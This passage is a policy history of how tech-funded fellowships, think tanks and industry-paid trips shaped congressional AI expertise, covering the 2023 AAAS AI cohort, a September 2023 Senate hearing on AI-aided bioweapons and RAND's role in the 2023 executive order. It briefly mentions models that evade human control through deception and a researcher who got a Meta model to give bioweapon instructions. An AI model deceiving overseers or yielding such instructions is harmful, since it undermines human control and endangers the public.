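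Zwetsloot told Politico that he hoped such fellowships would one day be "no longer necessary" because government would employ its own experts. That day still looked distant in October 2026. Irwin (2026), in *Is a new job in Rep. Moran's office a sign*, reported that no House member appeared to employ anyone who worked only on AI. Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, was about to hire the first such employee, in a job he called a fellowship.

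## Fellows and staff trips paid for by technology companies

Five technology companies provided about a third of the money for six specialists who started work in the Senate in October 2023. The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), a scientific society that has funded fellows in government for 50 years, chose them. Tim Stretton's complaint that the AI industry was inserting its staffers into Congress was more accurate about these six than about Horizon's fellows, who were paid by a foundation. Technology companies also reach congressional aides through nonprofits that fly the aides to company offices for a few days of tours and briefings.

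### Craig Mundie's proposal

The "rapid response" AI fellowship was the idea of Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive who still advised the company's chief executive and was also a strategic adviser to OpenAI. In July 2023 he had dinner with Sudip Parikh, the head of AAAS, and asked whether the incoming class of fellows had any focus on AI. AAAS takes one class a year, and Mundie argued that if this one included no AI fellows, Congress would have no AI specialists to advise it until September 2024. Bordelon (2023) described the dinner in Politico that December, in *Key Congress Staffers in AI Debate Are Funded by Tech Giants*. Mundie overstated the shortage a little, since Horizon already had a few AI fellows in Congress.

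Parikh agreed, and AAAS added six people, including Kiri Wagstaff, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, to the more than 270 scientists and engineers it was placing across Congress and federal agencies that year. Wagstaff had a panel interview by video on August 15, received an offer three days later and flew to Washington on August 30, as she recounted in *What I Learned as an AI Advisor in the U.S. Congress* (Wagstaff, 2025).

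Mundie also helped raise the money by sending a note to his friends. "Many of my friends run these companies," he told Politico. Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia all contributed, and AAAS put their combined share at roughly 35 percent. Foundations, nonprofits and individuals, including Mundie, gave the rest. Horizon, one of the nonprofits, gave $150,000 from what its director, Remco Zwetsloot, called "leftover general funds." Horizon relied heavily on funding from Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna at the time, so some of their money probably helped pay for the AAAS fellows too.

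AAAS normally funds its fellowships with money from the federal government, science foundations and nonprofits. None of the five companies gave to the wider program that year, so their money paid only for AI specialists in Congress. Google and OpenAI said they had never given to AAAS before. The companies may have acted out of self-interest, or perhaps nobody had asked them to give until Mundie did.

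Mundie said he had acted entirely on his own initiative and had not discussed the plan with any company he worked with. OpenAI confirmed that he had not acted on its behalf, and Microsoft declined to comment. His denial is plausible, but someone who advises two of the five donors is likely to see the subject much as they do, even without instructions.

### The six fellows

Wagstaff's slides list the members of the cohort with their backgrounds.

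| Fellow | Background |
|---|---|
| Cynthia Bailey | Stanford University; doctorate from UC San Diego |
| Serena Booth | University of Texas at Austin and Google; doctorate from MIT |
| Soribel Feliz | Microsoft, Meta and the State Department |
| Eoghan Stafford | Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research group; doctorate from UCLA |
| Rebecca Voglewede | National Institute on Deafness and Other Communication Disorders; doctorate from Tulane University |
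| Kiri Wagstaff | NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory and Oregon State University; doctorate from Cornell |

AAAS placed one fellow with the Senate Banking Committee and the others with Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds, Ron Wyden, Bill Cassidy and Mark Kelly. Heinrich and Rounds, two of Schumer's three allies on AI legislation, already had Horizon fellows, so again the fellows went largely to offices that were working on AI.

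Mundie defended the companies' role by arguing that lawmakers who want good policy should talk to "the people who actually are doing the stuff," rather than people with opinions about it. That is a fair argument for inviting engineers to testify, but it doesn't describe most of the fellows AAAS chose. Only two of the six had worked for a large technology company, so the program put few industry people in Senate offices. The others came from universities, government science and a policy research group.

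### The conflict-of-interest charge and the replies

Stretton thought the arrangement was improper regardless of who the fellows were. He said most people would be concerned if Bank of America or Chase were funding staff who worked on the Banking Committee. Sarah Myers West, managing director of the AI Now Institute and a former adviser to the Federal Trade Commission, said technology firms had a long record of using their money to "tilt the playing field in their favor." Other experts feared that Congress would neglect rules to protect people from biased or inaccurate AI systems.

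Julia MacKenzie, the chief program officer at AAAS, replied that no AI company could influence who became a fellow or which office the fellow joined. Google, IBM, Nvidia and OpenAI also said they had no part in selecting, training or placing fellows. Wyden's aide said the senator set the direction of his office's technology work, and a spokesperson for Sherrod Brown, who chaired the Banking Committee, said no one should doubt that Brown would stand up to industry. The offices of Heinrich, Rounds, Cassidy and Kelly did not answer Politico's questions about their fellows.

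AAAS's *Applicant Agreements & Signature* also bars fellows from giving special consideration to anyone who contributes to their pay, including AAAS itself. People coming from industry must resign from their jobs, so they cannot be on leave from Google while they advise a senator. They must disclose possible conflicts of interest, although a conflict does not disqualify them. These rules address favors for funders and former employers, but they can't do much about a fellow who hopes to work for a funder afterward.

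The replies cover who became a fellow and where each one went, and nobody has produced evidence against them. But the companies did help decide what the extra fellows would specialize in. The Senate got six more people who knew about AI, when it might equally have wanted six who knew about competition law or privacy enforcement. No donor had to ask the fellows for anything to get that result, although a Senate that understands AI better could just as easily regulate it more strictly.

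The Senate bars fellows from handling issues that touch their sponsor's interests. That rule is harder to get around here than it was with Horizon, because Microsoft and Nvidia plainly had a commercial interest in AI legislation. The defense has to be that AAAS pays the fellows and the companies only contribute to a pool, most of which comes from elsewhere. This may well satisfy the rule as written, but an aide could not tell from AAAS's name on a form whether AI companies had helped pay for a fellow.

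People from industry had a voice in choosing the AI fellows for 2025–26. AAAS chose six from more than 230 candidates, including Guenevere Chen, an electrical engineer at the University of Texas at San Antonio, who joined Senator Amy Klobuchar's office. Her interviewers included corporate chief technology officers and chief information officers, according to Wood (2025), who did not name their companies. Those companies may have given AAAS nothing, and the interviewers' presence is compatible with MacKenzie's assurance about the 2023 donors.

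The emergency measure Mundie proposed has become a regular program. In 2024 AAAS placed a neuroscientist with the Senate appropriations subcommittee that handles energy and water, according to UC Santa Cruz (2024). The following year AAAS (2025) again had six AI fellows among the 38 scientists it sent to Congress. Its examples of the issues they would work on included privacy, intellectual property, employment and innovation, but not catastrophic risk. For 2026–27 it renamed the program the Legislative Branch Cohort in AI and invited nominations from industry, according to Vanderbilt's *STPF Application Is Now Open* (2025). Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute objected in 2023 that fellows leave after a year or two, so Congress never builds up its own expertise. Making the cohort permanent doesn't meet that objection, because its members still change.

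### Kiri Wagstaff's year with Senator Kelly

Wagstaff, one of these fellows, has described her work in Kelly's office. She had spent 19 years at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, where she worked on machine learning for space exploration and on operating a Mars rover. She gave Kelly, a former astronaut, and his staff technical assessments of AI bills, and worked on legislation about NASA, aviation and commercial space flight. She also attended hearings, met constituents, companies and federal agencies to hear what they wanted, and taught the staff how to use AI in their own work.

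She also drew up a list of ideas for AI bills, and Kelly told her what he thought of them and which mattered most to him. One was consumer literacy, by which she meant teaching people what AI systems can and cannot do. Her example of the problem was a group of lawyers who filed court papers citing cases that a chatbot had invented. Wagstaff had written research papers and grant proposals, but she had never written a bill.

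Kelly, a Democrat, needed a Republican partner, ideally one on the Commerce Committee, which would consider the bill. Wagstaff's slides list the answers she got from other offices. One turned her down because Kelly was not on that committee, and another was busy with a different AI topic. A third asked, "Can you make it cost $0?" Eventually Mike Rounds agreed to lead the bill with Kelly. Rounds was an obvious person to ask because he co-chaired the Senate AI Caucus and introduced the bill as part of a package of five AI bills. The fact that he also had an AAAS fellow is therefore only weak evidence that the cohort was passing ideas from office to office.

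Kelly and Rounds introduced the *Consumers LEARN AI Act* (2024) on July 30, 2024, near the end of Wagstaff's year. It would have given the Secretary of Commerce six months to write a national strategy for teaching consumers about AI, then 120 days to produce campaign materials in English, Spanish and other languages. The campaign would have explained how to protect personal data and recognize AI-generated fraud, with examples from areas such as personal finance and health care. The bill authorized "such sums as may be necessary" through 2034. It did not address engineered pathogens, loss of control or a race with China, and it placed no duties on companies that build AI.

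The fellow whose work is best documented put a present harm into legislation, so this bill doesn't support the fear that outside money would fill the Senate with stories of AI catastrophe. It gives slightly more support to the fear that company money would produce legislation the companies liked. IBM had helped pay for the cohort, and its vice president for emerging technology advocacy endorsed the bill in Senator Mark Kelly's *Kelly, Rounds Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Enhance Consumer Literacy*. BSA, the software industry's trade group, also welcomed the bill, saying it would help spread the technology. A publicly funded campaign that makes consumers more confident about AI is useful to companies that sell it.

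IBM's support is weak evidence of influence, though. AARP, the lobby for older Americans, endorsed the bill because it could protect people against fraud, and Consumer Action backed it too. The bill also includes a finding that consumer education can supplement the responsibility of AI developers "although not replace" it, which would be an unlikely line in a bill meant as a favor to developers. Nothing connects IBM to the choice of subject, and Wagstaff's stated reason for choosing it was the harm that uninformed users do to themselves and others.

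It is hard to say how much difference Wagstaff herself made. In the abstract for Oregon State University's *What I Learned Serving as an AI Expert in the U.S. Congress*, she said she developed the bill and then worked for months with a team to get it introduced. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy and Literacy Work*, she said she worked with the team to research and draft it. In her slides, she thanks Kelly's legislative director, general counsel, legislative assistant and legislative aide by name. These accounts are consistent and suggest that she supplied the idea and much of the text, while the permanent staff knew how to turn them into a bill.

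Congress would probably have had an AI literacy bill without her. Senators Todd Young and Brian Schatz sponsored the *Artificial Intelligence Public Awareness and Education Campaign Act* (2024), which had a lower bill number than Kelly's and so came first. The Commerce Committee approved it and sent it to the full Senate in December 2024, further than Kelly's bill got before it lapsed at the end of that Congress.

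In May 2025 the four senators introduced a combined version, S. 1699 (2025). It kept a public campaign with specific examples of AI use, which, according to Wagstaff's slides, came from the two earlier bills, and extended it from one year to five. It dropped the national strategy and provided no money, which was roughly what the third office had asked for. The campaign would cover deepfakes, job opportunities and people's legal rights, among other things. BillTrack50, a legislative tracking service, lists no action on the bill since it went to committee the day it was introduced.

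Wagstaff was one of six fellows, and she was describing her own work. A fellow on the Banking Committee, or one who had come from Microsoft, might have had a quite different year. Still, one fellow could get a subject she cared about into a bill within eleven months, though she could not get the bill passed. Wagstaff (2026) said in a February talk, *What I Learned Serving as an AI Fellow in the U.S. Congress*, that there was still almost no federal regulation of AI. Companies that prefer little regulation may have welcomed that, but Congress had many reasons for not acting, and the fellows were probably a minor one.

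### TechCongress and corporate money

TechCongress, the other large supplier of technologists to Congress, refuses to take money from companies. Its founder, Travis Moore, once had to work out a position on a cybersecurity bill as an aide to Representative Henry Waxman, a California Democrat. He found no one in Congress who could answer his technical questions, so he asked a large technology company, and doing so made him "deeply uncomfortable." He wanted Congress to have its own people to ask.

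TechCongress's first funder was Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn. By 2023 Travis Moore said that the organization had shed its ties to technology money. TechCongress now says that it accepts no money from companies, that no funder supplies more than 20 percent of its budget, and that funders have no influence over who the fellows are, how it trains them or where they go. Its funders have included the Knight Foundation, which gave $2.25 million, and the Ford Foundation, which gave $615,000 for one year starting in October 2023. The Packard Foundation, whose founder also co-founded Hewlett-Packard, gave $450,000 in 2023 and another $450,000 in 2026, according to its grant listing *TechCongress Foundation*.

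TechCongress also avoids applicants with a single cause. Travis Moore told Politico that it was a "red flag" when someone wanted to work only on AI or only on cryptocurrency. This goes further than the other programs' promises not to screen for opinions, because it affects what kind of person applies. Someone who moves to Washington because they fear an AI catastrophe or want AI adopted faster is unlikely to present themselves as a generalist. TechCongress fellows were still working on AI at the end of 2023, for the House Science Committee, the Senate Commerce Committee and Senator John Thune, and TechCongress' *Where They're Serving* listed AI among the subjects for the 15 fellows who started in 2026.

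TechCongress has made one exception to its stated practice of avoiding fellowships about a single technology. In 2024 it advertised a 12-month AI Safety Fellowship, which would place people in executive agencies such as the Departments of Commerce, State, Homeland Security and Energy at $190,000 a year. TechCongress said it would run the program only once, to show the government that it needed such staff, and that an independent board would choose the fellows from applications with the names removed. The program's definition of safety included testing AI models as well as preventing disasters, so its fellows wouldn't necessarily work on catastrophic risks.

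Under the strictest version of TechCongress' rules, the AAAS cohort could not have been assembled, at least not in two months. At the opposite extreme, the Congressional Black Caucus Foundation had technology fellows in the offices of Representatives Barbara Lee and Bennie Thompson in 2023 who were "presented by" Google and Facebook respectively. Zach Graves, who runs the Foundation for American Innovation, compared this to the logos on a racing car and called it "almost certainly" unethical. Google and Meta, Facebook's parent company, said they had no say in choosing or placing the fellows. Anyone who reads the label knows which company paid, which is one advantage over the AAAS arrangement.

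Graves thought company-funded fellowships were a poor solution but better than having no expertise at all. Wyden's aide told Politico that congressional offices were "woefully underfunded" and that more money for staff would reduce the need for fellows. That funding would also remove most of the ethical argument. Travis Moore said in 2023 that two-thirds of TechCongress fellows wanted to stay in Congress when their year ended, and just under a third were able to.

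### Trips for congressional staff

Technology companies can reach permanent staff by inviting them to visit company offices. Congressional aides must disclose trips that outside groups pay for, and Sludge, an investigative news site, has used these filings to track the AI industry's share of the trips. During the August 2025 recess, outside groups paid for trips on which House and Senate aides visited Google, Meta, Palantir and SpaceX or heard from them at conferences. In *Congressional Staff Mingled With AI Giants Over Summer Break*, David Moore (2025) noted that the agendas for such trips usually included no watchdog groups to balance the companies.

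One frequent sponsor is the Innovative Future Collective, a nonprofit that two political fundraisers for Senate Democrats set up in December 2024 through their firm, Fulkerson Kennedy & Company. It has taken senior aides to San Francisco, Los Angeles, New York and London, where they stayed at a five-star hotel. It has also taken them to companies including Meta, Amazon, Palantir and the weapons maker Anduril. The group says the trips let lawmakers "directly witness AI's capabilities." David Moore (2026) reported in *AI Lobbyists Are Flying Congressional Staffers Around the Country on Luxury Trips* that 12 of the group's 15 advisers were current or recent corporate lobbyists, and that at least six of those worked for AI companies such as OpenAI or for the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz.

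The list shows whose lobbyists were close to the sponsor, but an adviser's client need not be a donor, so it does not prove that OpenAI helped pay for the trips. The filings identify the sponsor, the places and the companies, but David Moore found little public information about which AI policies the aides heard about. The sponsor also decides nearly everything the aides see during three days of company visits, whereas AAAS had no control over what Wagstaff proposed to Kelly once she was in his office. The aides probably hear much more about what AI can do for the economy and the military than about algorithms that discriminate or escape control.

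The trip closest to legislation took place at the end of May 2026, when the ITI Institute, an affiliate of the trade association Information Technology Industry Council, flew a dozen aides to Austin, Texas. Over three days they went on tours, attended dinners and met executives and lobbyists for companies including Dell, Google, Nvidia and Samsung. The guests included senior lawyers for the House Energy and Commerce subcommittee that oversees AI, an aide to House Majority Whip Tom Emmer, and the legislative directors for Ted Lieu and Valerie Foushee, who co-chair the House Democrats' AI task force. Four days after they returned, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a 269-page draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would require large AI developers to undergo outside safety audits twice a year and would bar states from passing new AI regulations for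 three years.

Shaw (2026) reported the trip for Sludge under the headline *Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants*. That description plausibly fits the subcommittee's lawyers, since committee staff normally work on such bills, but Emmer, Lieu and Foushee were not the members who published the draft. A 269-page draft could not have been written in four days, so most of the text must have existed before the aides got to Austin. The trip could have had more effect on later versions, because the sponsors had published the discussion draft in order to revise it.

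The draft was a mixed result for the trip's hosts. The trade association and its members had been lobbying for a federal law that would override state rules, limit developers' liability and keep safety standards voluntary. The draft blocked new state laws but required audits. The association's chief executive, Jason Oxman, praised the draft and said he looked forward to working on "preemptive federal AI legislation." J.B. Branch of Public Citizen, a consumer watchdog, said the draft "strips states of their authority to respond to real harms." States had passed more than 100 AI laws in 2025, on subjects such as discrimination by algorithms, privacy, deepfakes and automated hiring.

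## Committee staff and the Senate hearing of September 2023

Committee staff like the lawyers who went to Austin also plan the hearings where members of Congress question experts in public. Politico cited a September 19, 2023, hearing as evidence that donors' money was influencing senators. A researcher from RAND, a think tank that had just received millions of dollars from Open Philanthropy, warned a Senate subcommittee that AI could help a lone attacker start a pandemic. Senator Mitt Romney then said the testimony had "underscored the fright that exists in my soul." The transcript and the witnesses' written statements suggest that he already had much of that fear.

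### How staff build a hearing

Planning for a hearing starts with a memo to the committee chair. According to the Congressional Research Service's checklist for Senate staff (2009), the memo covers the need for a hearing, its scope, possible witnesses, political considerations and the expected outcome, which may be a bill or nothing beyond the hearing itself. An AI scenario can enter the planning through this memo without anyone outside the committee knowing. A memo proposing a hearing on threats to national security will lead to different witnesses than one on AI and consumers. Staff also collect background information from outside the Senate at this stage (Congressional Research Service, 2004), so a think tank that has already briefed them is better placed to supply it.

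Staff then look for witnesses, who can testify only if invited. According to a Congressional Research Service (2009) guide to witnesses, staff often interview candidates first, and committees pay careful attention to which viewpoints they include. In a later edition of the checklist, the Congressional Research Service (2017) tells staff to choose witnesses together with committee leaders, executive branch officials and "issue leaders," a term that could cover almost any advocate. After the interviews, staff know roughly what each person would say. If they pass over someone whose scenario doesn't suit the hearing, the public is unlikely to find out.

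Some committees ask for a range of views. The Finance Committee, for example, tells its staff to try for "a balance of views" early in its hearings and lets every member choose witnesses, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Senate Committee Hearings* (2026). Senate rules also entitle the minority party to call its own witnesses on at least one day of a hearing, except in the Appropriations Committee. This rule protects the minority party, but opinions about AI catastrophe don't divide neatly along party lines. If the chair and the ranking member, who leads the minority side, share a worry, both parties may be content with a panel on which nobody disputes it.

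Staff may meet witnesses beforehand to go over procedure. They also draft senators' opening statements and questions, so they can give a scenario more or less time than the witness would have. Witnesses submit long written statements and summarize them aloud, and a warning that no senator asks about will probably get little notice. After the hearing, staff may summarize the testimony and write more questions for the witnesses, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Hearings in the U.S. Senate* (2010). A senator who missed the hearing may read only the summary.

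### Three witnesses and their scenarios

The emerging threats subcommittee of the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee held the September hearing. Maggie Hassan, a New Hampshire Democrat, chaired it, and Romney, a Utah Republican, was the ranking member. They heard three witnesses in just under 90 minutes, according to the committee's printed record, *Advanced Technology* (2023). All three worked for think tanks and had previously worked for the government.

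| Witness | Think tank | Earlier government work | Main threats in written testimony |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gregory Allen | Center for Strategic and International Studies | Defense Department's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center | Cheap armed drones, engineered pathogens, forged media |
| Jeff Alstott | RAND | National Security Council, White House science office, intelligence research | AI-aided pandemics, cyberweapons and nuclear weapons |
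| Dewey Murdick | Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) | Department of Homeland Security, intelligence research | Disinformation, phishing and other crime made easier by AI |

In *Advanced Technology*, Allen (2023) argued that technology was making dangerous things cheaper. Islamic State forces flew more than 300 drone missions in one month of the 2016 battle for Mosul, mostly with commercial models that cost about $650 each. The American bioweapons program in World War II had employed about 4,000 people, but amateurs could now edit the genes of viruses. His written account of pathogens discussed gene editing but not AI. The threat he tied most closely to AI was forged media, which criminals had already used to impersonate chief executives and steal millions of dollars. He wanted the government to license the most advanced AI models and to spend another $44.6 million a year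 on the Commerce Department office that enforces export controls.

The pandemic scenario came from Alstott (2023), in *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies*. He wrote that existing AI models could already assist terrorists with "the conception, design, and implementation" of biological attacks that would cause pandemics. Without safeguards, he warned, better models would eventually let one person kill millions. Gene synthesis machines, which make DNA to order, were also getting cheaper and more common. He made six recommendations:

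1. Require the owners of large computing clusters, such as those with more than 10,000 advanced AI chips, to report them to the government, secure them and check who is running very large computations on them.
2. Require developers to protect powerful models from theft and leaks during and after training. The rule could start at models trained with more than 10^26 operations, several times more than any earlier system.
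3. Have independent assessors check these models for threats to national security before training, during it and before release, much as the Federal Aviation Administration reviews rocket launches. Developers might have to hold back unsafe models until they fixed them.
4. Create a "safe harbor" in which companies and agencies can share safety and security problems.
5. Require companies that sell gene synthesis services or machines to verify their customers.
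6. Require screening of synthesized genetic material above a certain length, such as 50 base pairs, for its potential to cause disease.

Ted Cruz later claimed in a letter to RAND that President Biden's executive order on AI captured all six (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024).

Alstott's written statement cited no study to support the claim about existing models, and the only other work it mentioned was testimony by RAND's president, Jason Matheny. When Hassan asked whether terrorists could use AI to develop biological weapons, Alstott said yes, but added that researchers were still working out how large the risk was. RAND was comparing how quickly teams with and without AI could design a biological weapon, and he could not discuss the intermediate results. A model can help an attacker, as a textbook can, without making a successful attack much more likely. The pandemic scenario depended on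 AI having that larger effect, which RAND was still trying to measure. Alstott also told the senators that there had been "fairly recent close-ish calls" with terrorists and bioweapons, but the record of them is classified, so the public cannot check it.

Another witness had already disputed the scenario in writing. Murdick (2023) thought that recent coverage of chatbots and pandemics "may exaggerate the threat," because a would-be attacker could already find scientific protocols online, learn lab techniques from YouTube and buy school-level kits for engineering bacteria. He called the threats from superintelligent AI "nebulous." His examples included criminals who used AI to buy chemicals for methamphetamine without alerting the police. He also wanted more scrutiny of the data and models behind sentencing algorithms, a common example of present harms.

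The two men disagreed about what holds attackers back. Alstott said that someone who knows how to build a nuclear bomb must still find the fissile material, but "all of our cells are the factories for a pandemic." He thought expert knowledge was the last barrier and that AI was lowering it. Murdick thought that barrier was already very low, and that the government should control physical materials by making DNA companies screen their orders. Alstott wanted that too, so his last two recommendations make sense whichever man is right. The biological argument for his first four depends on Alstott being right about knowledge, although those rules could also help against cyberattacks.

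Open Philanthropy was CSET's largest donor and had given RAND more than $15 million that spring, yet its grantees contradicted each other at the hearing. This counts against the idea that the donor had bought a single message. *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* mentioned that Murdick had testified with Alstott "on AI's long-term risks," but not that he had played those risks down.

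### The scenarios senators already had

In her opening statement, before any witness spoke, Hassan said that Congress had paid less attention to catastrophic risks, such as AI helping terrorists develop unconventional weapons, than to other AI risks. She was already working on a framework for research into safer AI, and she wanted Congress eventually to require all AI hardware to run only "fundamentally safe systems." This went further than anything the witnesses had proposed, and Murdick told her that he knew of no clear way to build such controls into hardware. She or her staff evidently found the idea somewhere else, but the transcript doesn't show where.

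Hassan's first question to Alstott at the public hearing came from the AI Insight Forum, the closed meeting that senators had held the week before. A researcher there had described spending $800 and a few hours getting Meta's AI system to provide instructions for developing a biological weapon. No senator asked Murdick why he found such stories less alarming. Hassan then asked Alstott whether drug traffickers could use AI to design new versions of fentanyl. No chemist was present, and Alstott admitted that he had only "adjacent knowledge" of the subject.

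James Lankford, an Oklahoma Republican, asked who would own the data if the government let companies train AI on its scans of vehicles at the border, and what would happen if a Chinese subsidiary later bought into one of those companies. None of the written statements had dealt with that question. He also pressed the witnesses to define "responsible AI," because Congress would have to put something into law.

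Politico wrote that the catastrophic message "landed with its intended audience," and quoted Romney's remark as proof. But before the testimony, Romney had said he was "more terrified about AI" than hopeful about it, and had listed remedies he had already heard about, including an international agreement, a new federal agency, testing before release and tracking advanced chips. The testimony did not create his fear, though it may have deepened it or made it more specific.

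Romney's prepared text (2023) gave a different impression. It began by calling technological innovation "a pillar of American strength" and warning that China sought supremacy in technology. Staff usually draft these statements, so his spoken remarks may have been closer to what he thought. He also seems to have picked up the fear outside his staff's preparation for this hearing, perhaps from the many briefings by technology industry "luminaries" that he mentioned.

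Romney said those luminaries were less involved in the "nitty gritty" of AI than the three witnesses, although none of the three worked for a company that built advanced models. He admitted that he understood about half of their recommendations, but he challenged the proposals he could follow. Allen suggested that makers of deepfake software should leave out the faint flush that each heartbeat brings to a face, so computers could spot the fakes. Romney replied that the Chinese, Russians and Iranians would soon be able to add it themselves, and Allen agreed that the rule would mainly stop amateurs. Nobody questioned Alstott's thresholds of 10,000 chips or 10^26 operations. Specialists have the most influence on details like these, because few senators or aides can tell whether a different number would be better.

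### Who chose the panel

The printed record lists five people who worked for the subcommittee, including staff directors for each party, but does not show who proposed the witnesses. It does not label any of them as the minority's witness. Hassan thanked Romney and his staff "for working with us on this hearing," so both parties' staff took part in some way. Nobody on the staff list has the title of fellow, though a fellow may still have helped.

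Staff had several ordinary ways to find Alstott. The full committee already knew RAND, because Matheny (2023) had testified there in March and mentioned AI's use in designing advanced biological weapons. In an April email that Politico obtained, Alstott attached a detailed proposal for licensing advanced AI and said he had shared it with about "40 Hill staffers of both parties." He asked the recipients to keep it off the public internet, and RAND's spokesperson said this was because it was not yet final. Politico did not name the 40 staffers, but if Hassan's or Romney's aides were among them, they knew roughly what he would recommend when they invited him.

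Open Philanthropy's grants to RAND may have helped pay for the research behind Alstott's proposal, but no public evidence connects the grants to his invitation. He would have been an obvious candidate for the panel even without them, because RAND had been advising the government on national security for 75 years and he had recently left the White House.

### Whether another panel was likely

The panel included no AI company representative, microbiologist, civil rights advocate, serving official or opponent of new regulation. All three witnesses thought the government might need a new agency or office to deal with advanced AI, and nobody argued that such a body would slow useful research or protect the largest companies. The lack of an opponent probably mattered at least as much as the lack of a witness on present harms, because Hassan and Romney were already inclined to regulate.

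Given the hearing's subject, a similar panel was likely. Homeland security subcommittees usually invite people with security backgrounds to hearings on threats to national security, and such people tend to talk about weapons. Hassan wanted to discuss catastrophic risk, so her staff would probably have found someone else to testify about it if Alstott had been unavailable. But they could have asked a biologist who shared Murdick's doubts to answer the pandemic questions. Choosing Alstott affected which remedies the senators heard about more than whether they heard about AI and bioweapons.

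RAND, where Alstott worked, could also have supplied a witness on present harms. Boudreaux (2023), in *Ensuring That Government Use of Technology Serves the Public*, told a House oversight subcommittee that June about the government's use of facial recognition, phone tracking and social media analysis, though that hearing was about the government's own use of technology. Critics of catastrophic scenarios were also available, including Deborah Raji, who studies the failings of current AI systems and had just attended the AI Insight Forum.

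Other AI hearings that autumn covered different subjects. One, on AI and American competitiveness, focused on the work of the national laboratories, according to Rev's *Senate Committee Holds Hearing on Artificial Intelligence and U.S. Competitiveness Transcript* (2023). In October, two House science subcommittees held a joint hearing on managing AI's risks. Watney's testimony there for the Institute for Progress, a think tank, *Where Can Federal AI R&D Funding Go the Furthest?* (2023), was about how the government should spend its research money. These two hearings show that witnesses from think tanks did not always bring disaster scenarios, but they are too few to show how often Congress heard about catastrophe that autumn.

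### Training and hiring since 2023

Romney's complaint that he understood only half of what he heard applies to many staff as well. One response has been to train current congressional aides. The Foundation for American Innovation runs a Conservative AI Policy Fellowship for mid-career staff from Congress and the administration. It also co-sponsors the AI Policy Leadership Network, which is for more senior policymakers and offers dinners, sessions with experts and trips to San Francisco to hear from AI companies, according to Transformer. Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI holds an annual boot camp for congressional staff.

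These programs avoid the main ethical objection to Horizon because their participants already have government jobs, so no donor has to pay their salaries. But the organizers choose the speakers, and the foundation has its own views on AI policy. An aide who attended might have learned to ask Alstott where the 10^26 figure came from, or might only have learned to prefer another think tank's number.

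Few aides have time to specialize. According to Irwin, personal staff usually get technical knowledge from committee staff, who prepare briefings for members, and then adjust it to their own member's priorities. Representative Nathaniel Moran, the Texas Republican who announced a dedicated AI post in October 2026, sits on none of the committees most relevant to major AI legislation. One of his committees, on competition with China, has technology staff but cannot send a bill to the House floor. His new employee, who will start with the next Congress, should give him advice that he couldn't easily get from a committee. He wants someone with experience in AI, policy research or national security.

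Moran already has firm views on AI. In June 2026 he introduced a bill to make leading AI companies report dangerous capabilities and security breaches, and in July he co-sponsored another that would require them to keep the ability to shut their models down. The new employee will therefore probably help with work Moran has already chosen, as most fellows do. Murdick had also recommended incident reporting in 2023, but for harms from AI generally, whereas Moran's bill concentrates on the most advanced models.

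In November Moran became a co-chair of the new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus with two Democrats, George Whitesides of California and Don Beyer of Virginia. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than two dozen House members had joined by December 1. They plan to help write AI bills and to act as a rapid-response group when an AI system malfunctions or someone compromises it, using members' contacts in industry, government and the intelligence agencies to find out what happened. That could be much faster than a hearing, but members would be relying on people they already know, possibly including staff of the company responsible, and the public might never learn whom they called.

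Democrats won both chambers in the midterm elections that month, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. The majority party hires most committee staff, so from January 2027 Democrats will choose most of the aides who write the memos and find the witnesses for hearings. Moran's employee will then be working for a member of the minority.

Democrats have not settled which committees will handle AI. Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become Speaker, declined in October to rule out a special House panel, but some incoming committee leaders have lobbied against one to protect their own jurisdiction. A special panel would need its own staff, who would have to decide which kinds of AI risk it covered. Democrats and outside groups have so far shown interest in AI companies' disclosure of safety incidents, federal agencies' use of AI for surveillance, and chip sales to China.

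## RAND and the 2023 executive order on AI

Jeff Alstott was circulating a plan to license advanced AI five months before he testified to Hassan's subcommittee. On October 30, 2023, six weeks after the hearing, President Biden signed an executive order on AI. The order did not create a license, but it included versions of several of Alstott's other ideas. Politico reported that December that RAND had helped write it.

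### The licensing proposal

*How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reports that Alstott sent the email mentioning his 40 congressional readers on April 19, 2023, to several members of the Omidyar Network, a group of policy organizations established by eBay founder Pierre Omidyar. The proposal's licensing requirements would "constrain the proliferation" of advanced AI systems. Alstott stressed that the proposal was "not a RAND report" and asked that both the document and his name be kept off the public internet. RAND spokesperson Jeffrey Hiday said he made the request because the proposal was unfinished.

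Hiday's explanation is believable, because people often circulate drafts for comment. But 40 staffers is a large audience for an unfinished document, and any of them could have started using it immediately, while opponents of licensing could not respond to a proposal they had not seen.

RAND reviews its research publications for quality and discloses who paid for them, according to a note in Alstott's September testimony. The April proposal was not a RAND publication, and RAND does not count testimony as a research publication. Staffers therefore got the licensing plan from a RAND scientist without the review that gives RAND's reports their authority, and probably without a funding disclosure. Open Philanthropy gave RAND $5.5 million in April. Hiday said its grants did not affect RAND's recommendations and that strict guidelines "prevent any funder from influencing our analysis or outcomes."

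Others were also promoting licensing. Jason Matheny, RAND's president, recommended it to the House Science Committee and in the Washington Post, and Sam Altman of OpenAI had urged Congress to adopt it. By September, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley had put it in a legislative framework. Showing that their version came from Alstott's would require his text and the names of the 40 staffers, and neither is public.

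### What section 4 of the order required

Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), set out eight guiding principles that covered civil rights, workers, consumers and privacy as well as safety. Catastrophic scenarios had the most effect on Section 4, which dealt with safety and security.

Much of that section concerned "dual-use foundation models," meaning large, general-purpose AI models that could seriously threaten security or public health. The definition's examples were models that could find and exploit software flaws automatically, evade human control through deception, or make it much easier for non-experts to build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

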